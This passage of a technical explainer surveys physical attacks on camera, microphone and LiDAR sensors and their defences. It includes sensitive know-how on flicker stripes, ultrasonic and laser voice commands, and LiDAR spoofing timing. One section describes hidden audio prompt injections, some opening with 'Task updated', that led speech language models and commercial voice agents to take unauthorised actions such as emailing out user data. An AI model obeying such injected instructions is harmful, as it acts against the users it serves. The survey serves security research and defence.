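A pixel on an image sensor turns light into electric charge, but its material can produce only a limited amount. Xiao and colleagues explain that above this limit the reading stays at its maximum however much light arrives. In the earlier example of two inks, glare narrowed the gap between the readings from 80 to 65. A lamp that adds 250 pushes both readings to the maximum of 255, which removes the gap, and no later processing can recover it.

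To blind a camera, the attacker needs a clear line to the lens but doesn't need to time the attack or know anything about the model. In bright surroundings, the blinding is often incomplete. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) reports that the light wipes out one area and its effect fades quickly further away, leaving much of the frame usable. Blinding is also easy to notice, and comparing consecutive frames caught every blinding attack simulated in the paper. Being noticed may not bother every attacker. The paper cites a 2019 news report about protesters in Hong Kong who used lasers against facial recognition cameras.

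### How flicker becomes stripes

Most cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image row by row. Suppose a sensor reads 1,000 rows in 20 ms. A lamp that flickers at 500 Hz goes through one light-dark cycle every 2 ms, while the sensor reads 100 rows. The frame therefore contains ten cycles, each with about 50 bright rows and 50 dark ones. People see steady light because the eye cannot follow flicker that fast.

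The stripes are clear only if the exposure is short. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, write the recorded picture as

I(x, y) = A(x, y) + L(x, y) · g(y).

Here A is the picture in ordinary light, L is the picture the lamp alone would produce at full strength, and g(y) is the lamp's average brightness, between 0 and 1, while row y is exposed. For a 500 Hz lamp that is on half the time, g varies as follows.

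| Exposure of each row | g in the darkest row | g in the brightest row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 0 | 1 |
| 2 ms | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 ms | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 11 ms | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With a 2 ms exposure, each row records exactly one flicker cycle, so the stripes disappear. Slower flicker would bring them back, but they would be broader.

The attacker controls only g, which has one value per row, or three with coloured lamps. In a frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the attacker can therefore set at most about 3,000 values, compared with 3 million for a digital attacker. Those 3,000 values are not independent, because neighbouring rows share most of their exposure.

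Shining light into the lens is a weaker attack on the four-pixel stop sign detector than changing its pixels digitally. The digital attacker moved each pixel ten steps in its own best direction, which lowered the score from 1.0 to −0.4. Light adds the same amount to both pixels in a row, with pixels 1 and 2 in the top row and pixels 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Ten steps on the top row would raise the score by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the attacker leaves that row alone. Ten steps on the bottom row change the score by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which leaves it at 0.7, and the detector still detects the sign. The attacker needs 34 steps on the bottom row to push the score below zero.

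### Finding stripes that work

Sayles and colleagues searched for the best stripes by averaging their effect over many possible pictures, as the designers of the 3D-printed turtle did. They varied the viewing angle, the colours and the position of the stripes. Position matters because the lamp and the shutter run on separate clocks. At 30 frames per second, a 500 Hz lamp goes through 16⅔ cycles per frame, so the stripes shift by about 67 rows from one frame to the next.

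Stripes cannot produce every wrong label, so the researchers first ran the search without a target, then chose one from the labels it was moving towards. In simulation, the classifier labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 99% of pictures, but a rifle "binoculars" in only 35%. With real lamps and a phone camera, it labelled the mug "perfume" in 84% of photographs at an exposure of 1/2000 s and 72% at 1/750 s. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 s. No single flicker pattern worked across a wide range of room lighting, so the attacker has to prepare several and switch between them.

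In this attack the lamp lights the object, so it needs a clear path to the object and not to the camera. Köhler and colleagues instead pointed a flickering laser at the lens. They assumed that the attacker cannot see the camera's video, in which case the stripes land on random rows. The number of rows that one flash affects is roughly

(exposure time + length of flash) ÷ time between rows.

With the 1,000-row sensor and an exposure of 0.5 ms, even the briefest flash affects about 25 rows. If the camera lengthens its exposure to 10 ms at dusk, the same flash affects about 500 rows, or half the frame.

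The laser produced stripes in the images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras tested, but not in those from the eighth camera, which has a global shutter that exposes every row at once. An attacker can still blind a global-shutter camera with the laser, because the shutter lets the light in.

Köhler and colleagues then added recorded stripes to driving and surveillance videos in software. At an exposure typical of a cloudy day, narrow stripes hid 51% of objects from one detector and 82% from a faster, less accurate one. The frame comparison had caught every blinding attack, but in one setting it caught only 6.55% of the striped frames. A small addition to the detector's network recognised stripes with about 99% accuracy, although the training and test stripes came from the same camera.

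### Stripes on a sign from a moving car

As a car approaches a sign, the sign moves and grows in the camera frame, so stripes that stay still in the frame slide across the sign. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, lit a real stop sign with flickering lamps and drove towards it at about 10 km/h. A roadside rangefinder tracked the car so that the lamps could adjust their timing and keep a similar pattern on the sign. The attacker has the most control when they can choose which wrong label the sign gets, but this requires access to the car as well as the sign. The researchers had to clip a sensor to the power cable of the car's camera to detect when each frame began.

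Timing made a large difference. Random stripes almost never changed the label. Designed stripes without timing control produced a wrong label in 54.5% of frames, but the label kept changing, which a car's software could treat as a fault. Tracking the car raised the share of wrong labels to 81.5%, and about half of all frames got the same wrong label. With the extra sensor on the cable, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 83.2% of frames. These percentages are averages for an attacker who knows the classifier's weights, while the 94% in the paper's abstract comes from the best run.

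The attack's success also depended on the sign's shape. In stationary tests where the attacker had no access to the model's weights and wasn't aiming for a particular label, the attack fooled the classifier on a stop sign in 81.9% of frames and never on a triangular yield sign. The attack could cause a sign to be misclassified but could not hide it from the car's detector.

Car cameras usually keep exposures below 1/500 s to avoid motion blur, which helps the attacker by keeping the stripes sharp. But Guo and colleagues found that the attack weakened as the surrounding light grew stronger. Bright daylight shortens the exposure but overpowers the lamp. The lamp stands out more in the dark, but the camera then lengthens its exposure, which blurs the stripes.

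### Pulsed light and high dynamic range

Many cameras handle scenes with both deep shadow and bright light by merging several exposures of different lengths, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). The short exposures keep detail in the bright areas, and the long ones keep detail in the dark areas. The merging software assumes that the light stays the same from one exposure to the next.

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsing lamp to break that assumption. They give 0.8, 6.25 and 50 ms as typical exposures for one kind of sensor. A lamp that emits a very brief pulse every 10 ms would hit the longest exposure five times and miss the shortest about 92% of the time, so the exposures would give inconsistent measurements of the scene's brightness.

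The researchers tested seven cameras in low light, with a pulsing lamp pointed at the lens from 2 m away. The controls were steady light of the same measured strength and flashes at random rates. The table gives the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under the pulsing lamp than under each control.

| Camera | Against steady light | Against random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
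| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (HDR not in use) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |

The Wyze security camera provides the best evidence that timing matters. Its picture was darker with the pulsing lamp than with no lamp. It also switched on its spotlight or infrared light in all ten trials with the pulsing lamp and in none of the 20 control trials. The merging software is secret, so the exact cause is unknown. Perhaps the software discards the long exposures as too bright and uses only a short one, which recorded almost nothing in the dark.

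The attacker cannot choose the outcome. Some cameras went dark, others became brighter, and the onn camera mainly lost contrast around the target. Between 27% and 30% of frames from the camera without HDR were also at least 50% darker than under the controls, so strong pulses evidently disturb parts of a camera's processing other than HDR.

Distance and room lighting limit the attack. The change in the iPhone's picture shrank by about 80% between 2 m and 8 m. It shrank by about 90% when the researchers raised the room light at the camera from zero to 27 lux, which is still dim. The lamp needs a line of sight to the camera, but its pulses don't have to match the exposures exactly.

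The eighth camera was a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs software called OpenPilot. With the lamp 3 m in front of a parked car, the part of the picture containing a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, amid glare. The display showed neither its usual green path nor the red one that marks an obstacle. Domeke and colleagues did not examine OpenPilot's internal detections, so the software may still have detected the cone.

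Some sensors record bright and dark areas at the same moment, such as by using two light-sensitive elements in each pixel. They should resist this attack because they leave no gap between exposures to exploit, but nobody tested one here. Software could also reject an exposure that is inconsistent with the others. In a simulation that always corrupted the long exposure, this reduced the typical error in brightness from 60% to 13%.

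### Infrared light on road signs

Many cameras have a filter that blocks near-infrared light, which people cannot see, but some omit it to improve night vision. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) exploited such a camera by placing a small fan with infrared LEDs on its blades in front of road signs. As the fan spins, the LEDs trace a disc or a pair of wedges, which the camera records in purple or magenta. The attacker can choose the shape and its position on the sign, which stripes do not allow, but has little control over the colour.

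A display 30 cm wide made one classifier mislabel a stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance from 5 to 20 m. A second classifier mislabeled it in 41% to 100% of frames. The two classifiers mislabeled a 30 km/h sign in 77% to 99.5% of frames at 10 m, but in only 2% to 17% at 5 m. The sign is therefore usually readable again at 5 m, 0.6 seconds before a car travelling at 30 km/h reaches it.

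Both classifiers read these signs correctly when the LEDs were off and the fan was still spinning, so the light caused the errors. Kühr and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success and did not try to produce a specific one.

The exposure has to last at least one turn of the fan, or the camera records only part of the shape. This restricts the attack to dim light, whereas rolling-shutter stripes need short exposures. A steady projection avoids the problem. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone an infrared torch through a patterned film onto road signs. They report that the attack worked in bright light and could produce a label the attacker chose.

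Both methods need a clear path to the sign, and an infrared filter on the camera blocks both. Visible light gets past the filter, but people may notice the pattern. A projector pointed at the lens, as in *GhostImage*, avoids this because its beam is so narrow that pedestrians do not see it, but the attacker has to keep the beam on a moving camera.

### Sound and the image stabiliser

Poltergeist, an attack tested on smartphones, uses sound to blur a camera's picture. It targets the optical stabiliser, which uses a gyroscope to measure how the camera turns and shifts the lens to compensate. Inside the gyroscope, a tiny mass vibrates on springs. Sound at the springs' natural frequency makes the mass swing further, so the gyroscope registers a turn even when the camera is still. The stabiliser then shifts the lens to correct for this false turn, which blurs the picture.

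The sound vibrates far too fast for a lens to follow, but the gyroscope's electronics sample the movement only at intervals. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) explains that, at 1,000 samples a second, a 20,010 Hz vibration gives the same readings as a slow 10 Hz swing, which the stabiliser can respond to.

The lens swings back and forth and slows down at each end, so it spends about 29% of its time in the outermost 10% of its range. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) notes that this gives objects a double edge instead of the even smear of poor focus. It also reports that stabilisers reach their limit at a shift of 1% to 3% of the image width, or 19 to 58 pixels in a frame 1,936 pixels wide. A stop sign that spans 30 pixels at 50 m could blur beyond recognition, but at 10 m it spans 150 pixels and much of it might stay recognisable.

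The attacker can influence the length and direction of the blur but cannot confine it to part of the frame. The attacker does not need a clear view of the lens, but the sound has to reach the gyroscope with enough force and at close to the right frequency. The attack does not work on cameras without a motion-sensing stabiliser.

*Banshee* shows that an attacker can do much more with better timing. It targets the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera. The attacker can push the camera's view in one direction by reversing the sound wave whenever the mount begins to drift the wrong way. The aim is to make a drone following one person switch to another. In simulation, the drone switched targets in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in a further 18.6%. Tests with a commercial drone, including some in flight, succeeded 95.5% of the time. However, the main version assumes that the attacker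 has already practised on an identical mount and attached a sound source and a motion sensor to the drone.

### Radio waves in the wiring

The wires between an image sensor and its processor can act as antennas. Xiao and colleagues note that these wires pick up a radio wave best when they are about a quarter of its wavelength long. The wave adds an unwanted voltage to the signal that carries the picture.

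Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, describe two effects of these attacks: wrong pixel values, which appear as scattered dots, and missing rows, which produce coloured strips. The strips appear because rows of red and green pixels alternate with rows of green and blue on the chip. If a row goes missing, the software treats the next row as the missing one and fills in the wrong colours.

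Radio waves pass through many materials, so the attacker doesn't need a line of sight. But the transmitter has to be strong or close. In laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues, it was 5 to 20 cm away. They used a steady wave, which disrupts the picture but doesn't add a chosen image to it. For finer control, the attacker has to change the signal once per pixel, in step with the sensor's readout, according to *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021).

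That study concerns CCD sensors, an older type that passes the charge from every pixel along a long, shared path. Its hypothesis is that this path makes CCDs especially easy to disturb. The camera that resisted Köhler's laser stripes had a CCD sensor, so a design that resists one kind of interference may be more vulnerable to another.

Ordinary shielding and filtering are not enough, since earlier attacks succeeded against devices that met the standards for electromagnetic interference. Zhang and colleagues propose monitoring the few covered pixels that many sensors already have, which requires no new hardware. These pixels measure the electronics' background level and never receive light, so a jump in their readings cannot come from the scene. If an attack has a 90% chance of passing unnoticed in any one row, and the rows are independent, its chance of passing unnoticed in 50 rows is 0.9⁵⁰,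 or about 0.5%.

In tests, the method scored an AUC of up to 0.996 out of 1. The covered pixels give a camera a rare way to tell a false signal from a real one, but only when the interference is in the electronics. An infrared pattern or a blurred image reaches the sensor as light, so the covered pixels stay dark and don't reveal it.

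## Sound, ultrasound and light aimed at microphones

A microphone picks up sound from every direction, even round corners, whereas a camera must be pointed at a sign to be misled by it. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) mentions attacks that worked from up to 6 m away with no line of sight between loudspeaker and microphone. The room makes such attacks difficult because it changes every sound played in it.

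### Why attacks on audio files fail when played aloud

A digital attack on speech recognition adds a faint waveform v to a recording x so that the software transcribes the result as a sentence the attacker chose. The attacker calculates v in much the same way as a change to a picture. Audio sampled at 16,000 samples per second gives the attacker 16,000 numbers to adjust for each second of sound.

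In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's method succeeded every time against the speech recogniser DeepSpeech when the altered files went straight to the software. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) reports that such files never worked when played through a loudspeaker. Loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies better than others, walls add echoes, and background sounds add noise. A recogniser also cuts the sound into short windows, and the attacker cannot know where in a window the attack will begin.

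The microphone records

y(t) = (h ∗ (x + v))(t) + n(t),

where n is noise and h is the room's impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker produced a single sharp click. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up delayed copies of the played sound, each at the strength that h gives for that delay.

Suppose a room has one echo, 60% as strong as the direct sound, that travels 17 cm further and arrives half a millisecond later. For a 1,000 Hz tone, that delay is half a cycle, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound and leaves 40% of it. For a 2,000 Hz tone, the delay is a full cycle, and the two add up to 160%. Two tones that were equally strong in the file now differ by a factor of four. If the microphone moves a few centimetres, the echo weakens different frequencies.

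Convolution is linear, so the formula has the same form as Mz + b for a camera, with h in place of M and the noise as part of b. The remedy is also the same, expectation over transformation, with rooms instead of viewing angles:

minimise the average over h and n of [loss of (h ∗ (x + v) + n) for the chosen sentence + λ · (size of v)].

Yakura and Sakuma designed their attacks by averaging over 615 impulse responses measured in real rooms and adding random noise. They kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where playback caused less distortion. They played each attack ten times through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone, and also broadcast it to a portable radio in the same room. For all six combinations of two music clips and three phrases, such as "open the door", they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the chosen phrase every time.

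That result somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice. For each combination, the researchers played 500 intermediate versions in that room and reported one that never failed, and an attacker can rarely run such tests in the victim's home. The added sound had about 1/22 of the music's power in the best case and was about as strong as the music in the worst. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something odd, often poor sound quality, but none made out the phrase.

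Yakura and Sakuma also tested one phrase with parts of the method left out. Without the room responses, the attack could still work, but the added sound needed about 22 times as much power with one music clip and 36 times as much with the other.

Protopopov (2026) ran a similar test on a newer recogniser in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, averaging over more than 700 simulated rooms. The best attack produced exactly the chosen sentence in four of ten playbacks. It succeeded once in ten without random time shifts and never succeeded without simulated rooms. A term meant to hide the attack beneath the original speech unexpectedly made it more reliable. However, versions with that term also took several times as long to compute, which may be the reason they did better. Listeners could still hear the attack as noise.

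An attacker who only wants to garble the transcript has an easier task, but playback alone also causes errors. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) therefore compared altered and unaltered speech, both played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones. The altered speech produced far more word errors, so the alterations caused errors beyond those from the room and the phones.

### Ultrasound that becomes speech inside the microphone

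All these attacks are in-band, using audible frequencies, so people nearby can hear at least a hiss. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used ultrasound instead. Voice assistants filter out frequencies above 20 kHz, but only after the signal has passed through the microphone and its amplifier, which can turn ultrasound into ordinary speech.

Let m(t) be the voice command, scaled to stay between −1 and 1, and let f be an ultrasonic frequency. The attacker varies the strength of the ultrasonic tone in step with the command:

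s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft).

If f is high enough, every frequency in s is above 20 kHz and people hear nothing. A perfectly linear microphone would output A · s(t), and the filter would remove all of it. Real microphones are slightly non-linear and add a squared term:

output = A · s(t) + B · s(t)².

Because cos²θ = ½ + ½cos 2θ, the squared term is

B · (½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²) + (B/2) · (1 + m(t))² · cos(4πft).

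The second part lies around twice the original frequency, so the filter removes it along with A · s(t). The first part gets through and consists of a constant, the command m(t) and a distorted copy of the command, ½m(t)². If m is a pure 400 Hz tone, the distorted copy adds an 800 Hz tone a quarter as strong. Real hardware can distort the command more. On one tablet, some ultrasonic frequencies produced extra tones stronger than the intended one, which a squared term alone cannot do.

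Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device with seven speech systems and counted a success only if the system got every word right. With laboratory equipment, the maximum distance at which a command worked ranged from 4 cm for an iPhone 6s to 175 cm for an iPhone 4s, with an Amazon Echo at 165 cm. An iPhone 6 Plus responded to the wake words "Hey Siri" from 2 cm but never recognised the command that followed. Two phones of the same model had different maximum distances, 21 and 30 cm. A portable setup built around a smartphone reached only 27 cm.

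Noise reduced recognition of long commands more than short ones. With street noise playing in the background, an Apple Watch recognised "Hey Siri" in 90% of trials but "Turn on airplane mode" in only 30%.

*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports success rates of 100% against an Android phone at 3 m and 80% against an Amazon Echo at 2 m. More power extends the range only up to a point, because the attacker's loudspeaker is also non-linear and begins to play the command audibly. One group split the signal across 61 loudspeakers to reduce this leakage and reached 7.6 m. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent the ultrasound through solid material instead of air, so obstacles mattered less, and activated six smartphones at rates above 89.8%.

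### Light that a microphone registers as sound

A laser can carry a command much further. In *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020), the attacker varies the beam's brightness to match the sound wave of a spoken command and aims it at the small hole that lets sound reach the microphone. The microphone's output then follows the changes in brightness.

Most small microphones contain a thin membrane beside a fixed plate. Sound bends the membrane, which changes the capacitance between the two, and a chip turns that change into a voltage. According to Xiao and colleagues, laser light produces heat, the heat causes movement, and the movement produces a voltage. As the beam flickers, the heating rises and falls, and the membrane moves as it would in a sound wave.

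The light also acts on the chip directly. Sugawara and colleagues opened a microphone and got the strongest signal when they pointed the laser at the chip, where light produces a current. Covering the chip with opaque resin removed that signal, but the microphone still responded to light on the membrane. They infer that the light makes the membrane vibrate, although they did not measure the movement. An attack through the sound hole probably uses both effects.

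Researchers used a laser to send four voice commands, including "Open the garage door", to the microphones of 17 devices. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised all four commands three times in a row. With a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer, the attack succeeded on two smart speakers at 110 m, the full length of the corridor. On phones, it succeeded only up to 5 or 10 m, even with a beam twelve times as strong.

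In a more realistic trial, the researchers aimed the weaker beam from a bell tower at a smart speaker on a window sill 75 m away. The speaker received the command through a closed double-glazed window on a windy night.

The attack can fail abruptly as distance grows. With the stronger beam, one small speaker recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 m and none at 27 m. The attacker also needs a line of sight and has to hit the small microphone hole, which is hard on a phone somebody is carrying. Thick fabric over the hole may stop the beam, though the attack worked through the thin cloth on some speakers.

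### Three grades of control

Drowning out a microphone is much easier than making it record a chosen sentence. Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019), in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*, define three grades of control over a sensor:

- Existential injection disturbs the readings by more than noise and rounding can explain, but the attacker cannot choose the result.
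- Selective injection makes one particular waveform appear in the output.
- Universal injection can make any waveform appear, apart from trivial ones.

An ultrasonic tone that only drowns out speech is an existential injection. DolphinAttack is closer to a selective injection, because only some commands get through on a given device. Light Commands is the nearest to a universal injection, because the bare microphone that Sugawara and colleagues tested responded to light flickering at any frequency from 20 Hz to 20 kHz.

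However, the three grades describe the waveform, and a voice assistant only has to recognise the words. Zhang and colleagues compared recordings of "Hey" using a measure of distortion on which speech systems usually accept scores below 8. The recording made with an ordinary loudspeaker scored 3.1, and the one made with ultrasound scored 7.6. The ultrasound recording is a poor copy of the attacker's waveform, but a recogniser may still understand it.

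### Attacks through the air on speech language models

Older assistants turned speech into text and matched it to a fixed set of commands. Many newer ones use speech language models, which take sound directly as input, give free-form answers and may operate other software. In *AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), the attacker waits for the user to finish speaking, then plays a sound that makes the model refuse to answer.

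The attacker does not know what the user will say, so the design averages over several user requests and room responses. It also varies the delay by up to a tenth of a second. The researchers' equipment detected the end of the user's speech and started the attack about 25 milliseconds later.

The table gives the share of trials that succeeded. In the over-the-air tests, the user's voice and the attack came from loudspeakers on opposite sides of a phone.

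| Model | Audio file | Through the air, 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | nearly 100% | 70% | 40% | 22% |
| SALMONN | nearly 100% | 84% | 68% | 44% |
| Average of eight models | nearly 100% | 78% | 60% | 37% |

The attack on Qwen-Audio never worked through the air when the researchers designed it without room responses, even though they set no limit on how strong the added sound could be. Placing both loudspeakers on the same side of the phone, 1 m away, reduced the share of requests on which the attack worked at least once in ten tries from 100% to 70%.

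These attacks require the model's weights, and one fixed refusal is an easy output to force. Files designed on surrogate models made GPT-4o-Audio, whose weights are not public, give the refusal at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of requests, depending on the surrogate. Attempts to get harmful answers from GPT-4o-Audio never succeeded.

Digital access makes more ambitious attacks practical. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, altered recordings that a user might ask an assistant to process, such as a meeting or a music clip. Average success rates on 13 models were between 79% and 96% on user requests not used in designing the attack. The altered recordings also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft take unauthorised actions, such as emailing out the user's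 information. The attack disguises its changes as natural echo. Playing such a file aloud would add the room's real echo to the artificial one, which could well spoil the effect.

Ordinary speech survives playback much better, just as printed words survive a camera better than faint pixel patterns. *AudioJailbreak* reports that an earlier attack on GPT-4o, which used persuasive text spoken aloud, was about as successful through the air as with direct input. The drawback for the attacker is that people can hear the words.

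In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) hide spoken instructions beneath the user's speech. Some versions use ultrasound, some make the words sound like background noise, and others use very fast speech or another language. The instruction may begin with a phrase such as "Task updated", so that the model treats it as a new command.

In a benchmark of audio files, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the hidden instruction in 69.1% of cases on average. The model ran in a sandbox with simulated tools, so the figure doesn't measure how often a real phone would carry out an instruction such as sending money. Liu, Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial phone with a built-in AI agent and found that some attacks still worked at different distances and angles. They present those trials as individual cases, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack would work in daily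 use.

An attacker may need a long, carefully worded prompt to overcome a language model's safety training, and *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) argues that earlier ultrasonic methods cannot reliably reproduce such prompts as speech across devices and rooms.

### Checking the voice, the signal and the command

An assistant can be set to accept commands only from its owner's voice, but early versions of this check were weak. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, and 35 of 89 others could then activate it. Sugawara and colleagues found that phones checked only the wake words, so they accepted a man's command after a woman's "Hey Siri". On each of the four phones and tablets they tested, one of 18 stock synthetic voices passed as the owner's.

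Checking the whole command would close the second gap, but attackers can target the voice check. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts how a recording will sound after playback, which helps an attacker design sounds that pass the check. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that many assistants serve several people or passing strangers, who have no stored voice sample.

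Manufacturers have better options against ultrasound. If a microphone does not respond above 20 kHz, the squared term cannot convert ultrasound into an audible-frequency command, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the iPhone 6 Plus's resistance to its microphone. For existing devices, they propose software that detects the distortion left by the conversion. Their classifier made no mistakes, but they tested it on only 14 recordings, all of the same two words. Liu, Zhu and colleagues use ultrasound to garble hidden commands without affecting normal speech, and report blocking more than 98% of inaudible attacks.

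An opaque barrier inside the microphone would block a laser but let sound through, because sound bends around the barrier and light does not. A device with several microphones can also check for an attack by comparing their signals, since a voice reaches all of them and a narrow beam reaches only one. An attacker can respond by using a wide beam or several lasers. According to *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023), a laser also leaves traces in the recorded signal that software can look for.

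An audible instruction is harder to filter out because it is within the frequency range of speech and may itself be normal speech. Liu, Li and colleagues separate overlapping voices and check whether they appear to come from the same speaker. Their method distinguished attacks from normal speech with up to 96% accuracy, but it raised more false alarms when many people were talking, as at a family dinner.

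A voice assistant can also ask for confirmation before it does anything serious. A spoken PIN is weak confirmation because an eavesdropper can reuse it. One smart lock in the Light Commands tests also allowed unlimited guesses, so a synthetic voice taking 13 seconds per guess could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 36 hours.

A voice assistant can ask a simple, random question before carrying out a command. This is harder to answer for an attacker using a laser from the far side of a closed window, who cannot hear the question. An attacker with a hidden loudspeaker and microphone in the room could hear and answer it. Requiring confirmation on a locked phone's screen avoids that problem but removes much of the convenience of speaking to a device.

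## Timing and aim against LiDAR and radar

Many self-driving cars use LiDAR (light detection and ranging) to measure the shape and position of objects around them. Cameras and microphones record whatever light or sound reaches them, but a LiDAR sends out its own laser pulses and times their reflections, so an attacker's light has to arrive at the right moment.

The LiDAR calculates

distance = c × t ÷ 2,

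where c is the speed of light and t is the time between firing a pulse and receiving its reflection. The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. A reflection from 30 m away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. To move that point by 1 m, an attacker has to shift the return by 2 ÷ c, or about 6.7 nanoseconds. The LiDAR repeats the measurement in thousands of directions and combines the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map in which an object detector looks for cars and people.

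The real reflection also reaches the receiver, so the false pulse has to be stronger. This is fairly easy, because the reflection scatters and fades on its way back, while the attacker's laser shines straight into the receiver.

### Why an attacker has to predict the scan

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, trace these attacks to a relay demonstrated in 2015, which detected the LiDAR's pulses and sent copies back. A relay can't make an object appear nearer than itself. Suppose the attacker is at distance D and wants a false point at distance d. The false pulse has to arrive 2d ÷ c after the LiDAR fires, and it needs D ÷ c to get there, so the attacker must fire

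(2d − D) ÷ c

after the LiDAR does. But the LiDAR's pulse takes D ÷ c to reach the attacker, and a relay can't respond before then. The false point is therefore at least as far away as the relay. An attacker 30 m away who wants a false car at 10 m would have to fire 33 nanoseconds before the LiDAR, whose pulse reaches the attacker 100 nanoseconds after it fires.

A relay can also create a false object only in its own direction, because a scanning LiDAR's pulse reaches the attacker only when the LiDAR points that way. The false object would always appear behind the attacker's equipment, so the car has more reason to avoid the equipment than the false object.

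Synchronised spoofing removes both limits. The attacker detects one pulse, uses the known scan order to work out when the LiDAR will fire in every other direction, and times the false pulses to match. The same method can hide an object. Many LiDARs discard points closer than a minimum distance because such short return times are hard to measure, so an attacker can make an object's points disappear by moving them within that distance.

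### Could an attacker inject any pattern?

A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points spread over 15 degrees. Early synchronised attacks produced about ten false points in 2017, and later ones produced 60 and then 200. To make up the shortfall, researchers looked for small arrangements of points that a detector would mistake for a car, and tested them on recorded data. They assumed that a real laser could put every point where the design required it, which nobody had tested properly. This assumption resembles the digital attacker's freedom to add any d to x.

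Sato's team tested nine LiDARs to see whether an attacker could inject a chosen pattern of points. It worked on the VLP-16, a rotating sensor that nearly all earlier studies had used. With better optics and timing, the researchers injected more than 6,000 points over more than 80 degrees and formed recognisable text, a person and a car. Each point was off by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 cm between frames, equivalent to timing errors of 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds. With this many points, an attacker can draw a complete car and doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the detector.

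The VLP-16 was also the only LiDAR on which the attacker could inject a chosen pattern. It fires one laser at a time in a fixed order. The VLP-32c, from the same manufacturer, fires two at once, and the attacker's wide beam affects both measurements equally, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. Newer sensors vary the timing or shape of their pulses. On the five newer LiDARs of the seven in the main comparison (see table), the injected points landed at random distances.

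| LiDAR | How it fires | False points injected | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | One laser at a time, fixed timing | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Two lasers at a time, fixed timing | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| OS1-32 | Random timing, rare wavelength | 28 | 28 |
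| XT32 | Fingerprinted pulses | 113 | 113 |

The sensors record very different numbers of points, so the totals are not comparable across rows. The OS1-32's low figures are weak evidence about its design, because the researchers could not buy a strong enough laser at its wavelength. An unusual wavelength protects a sensor only temporarily, and only if the sensor has a filter. The L515 also uses an unusual wavelength but has no such filter, so the researchers' ordinary laser affected it.

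### Removing objects without synchronisation

Removal worked on more sensors than chosen patterns did because it needs less control. Sato's team fired pulses more often than the LiDAR did, so at least one reached the receiver during every measurement. If the attack pulses are a time T apart, the first arrives at a random moment within T after the LiDAR's own pulse, and the point appears at a random distance between zero and c × T ÷ 2. With T at 400 nanoseconds, a point on a car 20 m away could move to any distance up to 60 m. This is only existential injection, but scattering the car's points is enough to destroy its shape.

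Outdoors, the attack hid five real cars for more than ten seconds from PointPillars, a detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, lists high continuity as a condition for a removal attack to cause a collision, since the vehicle can brake if the hidden car reappears for long enough. In simulated driving at 40 km/h, every attack on a VLP-16, VLP-32c or Helios LiDAR that began 18 m or more from a stationary car caused a collision. Attacks that began at 10 m caused one collision in 30 trials, presumably because the vehicle was already braking.

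### What random timing and fingerprints stop

Manufacturers added both features to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another, and their effect on attackers is a by-product.

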